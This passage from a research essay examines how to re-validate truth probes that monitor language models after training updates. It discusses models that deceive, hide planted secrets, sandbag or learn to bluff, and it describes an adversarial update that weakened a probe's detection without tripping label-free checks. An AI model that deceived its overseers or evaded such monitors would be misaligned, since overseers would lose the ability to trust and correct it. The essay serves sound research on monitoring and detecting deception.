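- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This holds for any strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that it could output any of them.

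To prove the second result, let Y be the true answer, E the evaluator's answer and D the agent's. One goal rewards D = Y and another rewards D = E. During training E always equals Y, so both goals lead to the same behavior and reward. An agent with the second goal therefore passes every test, but gives the wrong answer in a new situation where E is wrong.

The title overstates the theorem, which shows that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty but doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. The result depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions, whereas real training algorithms favor some over others. If they favor simple ones, the outcome depends on whether honesty or simulation is simpler for the model in question. The theorem also covers only strategies that rely on the agent's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability, which examines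 the agent's internals, as a possible source of better feedback.

Other assumptions narrow the result further. One is that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes a model with concepts that people lack. Allowing for such concepts would probably make the developers' task harder. Another is that questions can only be about the value of a variable, not about causes. The first result also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its reward, which excludes an AI whose answers lead people to act.

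A truth probe is not an agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The core of the argument applies to probes only if the model linearly represents something like "people would accept this", because otherwise a linear probe can't learn it. Whether probes learn this instead of truth is therefore partly an empirical question.

### Testing where the model gives known false answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) provide the most hopeful evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, the error was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt.

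A probe that predicted Bob's answers would have averaged an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, while one fitted with correct labels in Alice's contexts reached 0.87 on hard questions. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. So probes fitted where the model's output matches the truth often still track the truth where the two differ, even on harder questions.

Probes in middle layers transferred well from Alice to Bob, while those in later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer where a probe's validation AUROC gets at least 95% of the way from 0.5 to the best layer's score. Many of Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes failed only in later layers, so this rule might have avoided those failures. But in one test where Gemma had to infer the bit, ally-fitted probes scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer sampled. Gemma also gave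 allies the wrong answer on 27% of trials, which may partly explain the low scores.

Unlike an ordinary validation set, these tests include labelled cases where the truth and the model's answer differ. But it is hard to know what the model represents in those cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger to an opossum playing dead, because the model may be acting on reflex, with no aim of misleading anyone. Training could even have taught the model that the trigger changes which answer is right, in which case a faithful probe would report the wrong answer as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes test data of this kind, from models that answer true-or-false questions wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger such as a formal greeting.

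Prompting a model to deceive raises a similar problem. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a test that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalize a probe that accurately tracks the model's beliefs.

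*Did you lie?* (2026) uses models for which there is better evidence of what they know. One of its 13 fine-tuned models does badly on math questions in English but performs normally in other languages, so it still has the ability. The models describe their hidden behavior in their written reasoning, then deny it when asked. These written admissions make the labels more convincing, but they may favor probes that detect talk of deception rather than deception itself. Smith and colleagues warn that labels based on written reasoning count any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest.

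### Consistency and causal tests

A developer can also test a probe without knowing any answers, by checking whether its outputs fit together. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that looks for a direction whose probabilities for a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ add up to 1. Part of its loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]².

If a probe gives "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0 when it gives the negation 0.1 and 0.49 when it gives the negation 0.8. This works even for statements that nobody can judge.

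But a probe that tracks what people would believe also passes this consistency check, because people who believe that the diamond is in the vault also reject the negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy this kind of consistency. In their experiments, the method often found the most prominent feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar failure on political statements. Most methods' labels matched political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked for correctness.

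Human judgements can also be consistent and wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), annotators looked at pairs of blog posts and chose the one more likely to have a male author. Their answers were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A consistency test is therefore useful for rejecting a probe after an update, but passing it is weak evidence that the probe tracks truth.

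Causal tests change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's behavior changes. They can show that the model is sensitive to that direction, which an accuracy score cannot show. *MechELK* (2026) uses causal probing to separate latent knowledge from spurious correlations, and reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

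However, the direction with the largest effect need not be the best one for detecting truth. Jayabahu added probe directions to the activations of a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, then measured how often it told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Varying the strength of the ally-fitted direction moved this rate between 16% and 93%. The direction fitted on both kinds of trial read the bit better but moved the rate only between 37% and 52%.

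This makes sense if the ally-fitted direction is closely tied to the answer, because pushing on it should then change the answer. The experiment also applied the same push on every trial, so it can't distinguish a model that uses the bit from one that has become biased towards a particular answer.

### Models with planted secrets

Another approach is to give a model knowledge that it conceals. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. The developer knows the fact and can test whether a probe detects it. The model's use of the fact is evidence of its knowledge that doesn't depend on its statements.

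Planting a belief is less reliable when the model doesn't have to act on it. A common method is to train on documents that describe an invented world, like those about Nexus Research. Slocum and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that this doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the belief is implausible. If the model has also learned to hide the belief, asking it won't show whether the belief was implanted.

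*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which learned in training to conceal what they know about sensitive topics, so researchers did not have to plant a secret. Activation probes detected the models' lies about as well as a simple classifier built from a language model, with less computation. This is a more realistic test than an artificial trigger, although censorship is only one reason a model might give false answers.

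Re-validating a probe with planted secrets requires the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model, which can itself make a frozen probe less accurate. The probe's failure on the copy may then be weak evidence that it fails on the original. Somebody also has to know the secret, so the test can't show whether the probe works on knowledge that no person has. The closest substitute is to withhold known answers when fitting the probe, as Mallen and colleagues did with hard questions.

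### What realignment restores

Realignment, which maps the changed model's activations back to the old ones, needs no labels, but it doesn't avoid the problem because it is designed to reproduce the old activations and therefore the old probe scores. If the probe tracked the model's answer before the update, successful realignment will make it track the answer again.

Realignment is also unreliable for anything the model has newly learned. Suppose the old model missed a bug, so the probe gave the program a score of 2, meaning "correct", and the new model detects the bug. A map that perfectly reproduces the old activation will also reproduce the score of 2, although a faithful probe should now score the code as faulty. A map fitted on other programs might give the right score for this one, but a close match to the old activations is no evidence that it will.

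## Choosing what should trigger a re-validation

A developer can retest a truth probe after every change to the weights, on a fixed schedule, when a detector signals an internal transition, or when the probe's scores start to change. The best choice depends mainly on how often probes fail and how many resources each test takes.

| Trigger | What it requires | Where it works best | Main weakness |
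|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight update | A record of updates | Separate fine-tuning runs | Pre-training changes the weights at every step |
| Fixed schedule | A suitable interval | Gradual decline | A failure can last a whole interval |
| Detected transition | A detector with known error rates | Failures that follow a sudden change | Slow drift |
| The probe's own scores | Stored test cases | Shifts in the scores | A change of meaning |

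### Updates and schedules

Fine-tuning is an easy trigger to choose because the developer knows when it happens and can re-validate then, as Duan advises. After quantization, Duan suggests light spot checks.

The rule is much less useful when the weights change all the time, as they do in pre-training and would in a deployed model that learned from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions, so there are no separate versions to test. The Initiative suggests limiting how far such a model may drift from the one evaluators tested, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds that limit, but notes that no mature theory exists for setting these triggers.

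A fixed schedule avoids the question of what counts as an update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends testing for drift in general behavior every 25 to 50 steps and measuring at every checkpoint how the internal representations have moved.

With a test every T steps, a failure that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 steps on average. T is hard to choose because probes last for such different lengths of time. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, while the best probe that Liu and colleagues tested lasted for more than a million.

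Re-validating on a schedule works well when a probe declines gradually. Ravulapalli and Chadha froze a probe before reinforcement learning on a coding task, and its score fell at each checkpoint, from 0.864 to 0.714. The scores of refitted probes fell only to 0.792. A few scheduled tests would have revealed the decline whether or not the model reorganized suddenly.

### When a detector is worth having

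In a hypothetical example, a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints, and the probe has failed at 20 of them. A detector raises an alarm at 80% of the failures and at 5% of the other checkpoints. It therefore gives 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, 65 in total, and misses 4 failures. The probe has failed at about 25% of the checkpoints with an alarm (16/65) and about 0.4% of those without one (4/935).

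Let c be the cost of a re-validation and L the cost of relying on a failed probe until the next checkpoint. If the probe has failed with probability p, skipping the test costs pL on average, so testing is worthwhile when

p > c/L.

The detector helps only if its output changes the decision. If c/L is below 0.4%, the developer should test even when the detector is silent. If c/L is above 25%, the test isn't worth its cost even after an alarm. Only between those two figures should the developer test after alarms and skip the other checkpoints. The table gives the total cost of each policy, in units of c:

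| Cost of relying on a failed probe | c/L | Test every time | Never test | Test after alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4,065 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 465 |
| 3 | 33% | 1,000 | 60 | 77 |

These totals leave out the resources needed to run the detector. When L is 100 times c, the detector saves 535 units over 1,000 checkpoints, so each run must use less than about half the resources of a re-validation. This is a serious problem for the LLC because each estimate can take thousands of sampling steps, while retesting a frozen probe may only require running a few hundred stored statements through the model once. A detector that needs this much compute makes more sense for deciding when to pay for fresh expert labels or train copies of the model with planted secrets.

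The absence of an alarm is less reassuring when failures are common. Duan found large drops in AUROC in 43% of cases after ordinary adapter fine-tuning. If 430 of the 1,000 checkpoints had failed, the same detector would miss 86 of them, and the probability of failure would be about 92% after an alarm and 14% without one. A developer should then skip the test when there is no alarm only if the test costs more than about a seventh of L. Some of those large drops left a usable probe. If we count only the roughly 14% of cases in which Duan considered the probe unusable, the probability of failure without an alarm would be about 3%.

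The invented detector may also be unrealistically accurate. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) applied three standard methods for finding change points to label-free signals from training runs. In some of these runs, the learned representation became less readable. Even the best combinations of signal and method, chosen in hindsight, gave an alarm within ten epochs for only 9 of 26 declines, and they also gave alarms in some runs without a decline. With that detection rate and 5% false alarms, the probability of failure in the first example would be about 12% after an alarm and 1.4% without one, so the detector would be useful over a much narrower range of costs.

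The calculation also treats every checkpoint separately, whereas a failed probe may stay broken until somebody tests it. Suppose the 20 failures start at different times and each lasts until the next test. With 65 evenly spaced tests, the developer would test about every 15 checkpoints, and failures would go unnoticed for about 7 checkpoints on average. The detector would catch 80% of failures immediately. The rest would go unnoticed until a false alarm prompted a test, which happens about every 20 checkpoints, so the average delay over all failures would be about 4 checkpoints. The detector still does better on average, but some failures could last much longer than 15 checkpoints. An occasional scheduled test would limit that delay.

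Finally, the example assumes that re-validation detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, both limits on c/L fall by half, to about 0.2% and 12%. If it can't detect any, it isn't worth running, whatever the trigger.

### Checking the probe's own scores

A developer can also look for changes in the probe's scores directly. Shire and Kim propose a check that needs no labels beyond a stored set of benign prompts, the ones used to set the probe's threshold T:

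1. Before the update, record the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the prompts' scores.
2. After the update, run the same prompts through the new model and record the new values, μ₁ and σ₁.
3. Treat both sets of scores as normally distributed, and estimate how much the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

4. Raise an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

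Suppose the benign scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. An update raises the mean to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.1. The estimated false-positive rate rises to about 2.6%, so the check raises an alarm. Either change alone would raise the rate to about 1.7%, which is not enough to trigger the alarm.

Shire and Kim tested this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on a separate set of benign prompts had at least doubled or halved.

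| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 0.936 | 0.886 |
| Test for any difference in the scores | 0.966 | 0.543 |
| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The AUROC rule missed almost everything because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Counting prompts worked about as well as estimating the rate. However, with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, only about ten start above the threshold.

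About two-thirds of these combinations were damaged, so around 15% of those the rate check cleared were damaged. If only 2% had been damaged, as in the first invented example, the same error rates would mean about 0.2% of the cleared combinations were damaged. But the check's error rates can vary between updates. When Shire and Kim moved probes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version, only about 3 of the 15 layers tested were damaged, and the check typically found one of them.

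The check only requires running the stored prompts through the model once. For a truth probe that flags false statements, the stored set would contain true statements. Nobody seems to have tested the method on truth probes, but nothing in the calculation is specific to harmful prompts.

A developer who repeats the check throughout training can also combine the readings. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring as a rule that raises an alarm the first time a statistic W exceeds a limit b. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays detection. One standard statistic, CUSUM, adds up small deviations:

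Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

where zₜ is the number of standard deviations by which reading t exceeds its normal value, and W starts at 0. If every reading is one standard deviation too high, none of them stands out. But W grows by 0.5 each time, and passes a limit of 4 at the ninth reading. This rule can detect a slow drift that involves no transition.

### Deciding which probes to test first

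A developer with many probes may not have time to test them all after an update, so Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose. The inputs include the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original performance and the geometry of the original activations, all of which are available before anyone evaluates the updated model.

If a developer can test only 30% of the probes, choosing them at random finds 30% of the failures on average. Duan reports that the predictor caught up to 38 percentage points more failures than simpler ways of choosing. It also ranked damage better than the best lookup table for a kind of update missing from its training data (rank correlation 0.72 against 0.58). But the improvement was small when Duan held out one of the two language models (0.67 against 0.64).

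Duan calls this "triage, not certification". The predictor doesn't measure the changed model, so it can't detect an unexpected event during training. It also learned from AUROC losses, so it may give low priority to a probe that still ranks statements well but whose threshold no longer works.

### Failures that the scores do not show

The rate check uses only benign prompts, so it can miss a loss of detection. Shire and Kim tried to exploit this by training updates that lowered the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt at a time. For one of three categories, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the rate check or the AUROC rule. A test on labelled harmful prompts from each category flagged all three successful attempts, but Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the attack results.

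A change in what the probe tracks is harder to detect because of the aliasing problem. If a probe began to track what people would believe rather than what is true, and people judged every stored statement correctly, the rate check, the AUROC and the number of errors at the threshold could all look normal.

A transition detector may have an advantage here because it measures the model rather than the probe's scores, so it might raise an alarm even if every stored score were unchanged. But the alarm would only prompt a test, and the probe would still pass unless the test included cases where the two meanings give different answers.

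### An experiment to test the trigger

No published study seems to have followed both a transition detector and a frozen truth probe through the same training run. Howe tested detectors but no truth probes, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* tested truth probes but no detectors. *The Ignition Index* (2026) ran a change-point detection algorithm, but no frozen truth probe, on 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and found a change at step 256. That change probably came too early to matter for a truth probe, since even refitted probes were no better than guessing at step 1,000 in the much larger Pythia-6.9B.

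The closest study is *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. The model received a reward of b for bluffing, defined as answering "derivable" without a valid proof. It received a reward of r for answering "underivable" only if it also correctly listed everything that does follow, which the starting model did with probability p. When the conclusion is underivable, bluffing therefore earns a higher reward on average if pr/b is below 1. With p at 0.77 and r at 1, this happens whenever b is above 0.77.

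This ratio made it possible to forecast a change in behavior without looking inside the model. In the experiments, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing, while runs with a ratio well below 1 usually ended that way. Some runs with a ratio just below 1 recovered because the model got better at producing valid lists.

Bottman and Oblomkov also froze a linear probe before this training. It was 99% accurate on the original model. In ten runs where honesty collapsed, its AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original threshold it classified 55–98% of underivable conclusions as derivable. The scores of underivable conclusions had risen towards those of derivable ones. A rate check that stored only derivable conclusions could have missed this, because the errors were on underivable ones.

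They report probe results only for the last checkpoint of each run, so the results don't show whether the scores moved suddenly or whether they moved before the answers did. They also had no detector of internal transitions. An experiment on the trigger would need to add both:

1. **Freeze a working probe.** Train small models until a truth probe passes validation, then fix its weights and threshold. The test cases should include some where the truth and the model's answer differ.
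2. **Plant transitions at known times.** One group of runs could start receiving repeated text, so that induction heads form. Another could switch to a reward that favors bluffing. In a third, researchers could rotate the residual stream by hand, which would break the probe at an exactly known step without changing the outputs.
3. **Train matching control runs.** These should receive a similar change in data or reward but not undergo the transition. For example, one-layer models can receive repeated text without forming induction heads, and a bluffing control could use a payoff ratio above 1. Otherwise, a detector might get credit for noticing the new training recipe. Some runs should also drift slowly, so that the probe fails without a sudden change.
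4. **Measure everything together.** Every 25 steps, record the detector's signal, the frozen probe's AUROC and error rates, a refitted probe's AUROC and the label-free rate check. Keep these checkpoints for later analysis.
5. **Define failure in advance.** A probe might count as failed if its false-positive rate doubles or its detection rate falls by 10 percentage points at two measurements in a row.
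6. **Score new runs once.** Set the detector's threshold on one group of runs, then report lead times, misses and false alarms on another. Also compare it with a fixed schedule that uses the same number of tests, counting the checkpoints at which a failed probe goes unnoticed.

The controls should also include runs that reorganize without harming the probe, where any alarm counts as false. If none of 60 independent control runs produced an alarm, the false-alarm rate per run would probably be below about 5%. This many runs is practical with small models. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card.

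If probe failures follow the alarms closely enough for the trigger to work better than the schedule, the trigger would be worth trying on larger models. The runs by Bottman and Oblomkov would be a good place to start, because most lasted only 100 to 160 steps and researchers could measure both the probe and the detector at every step.
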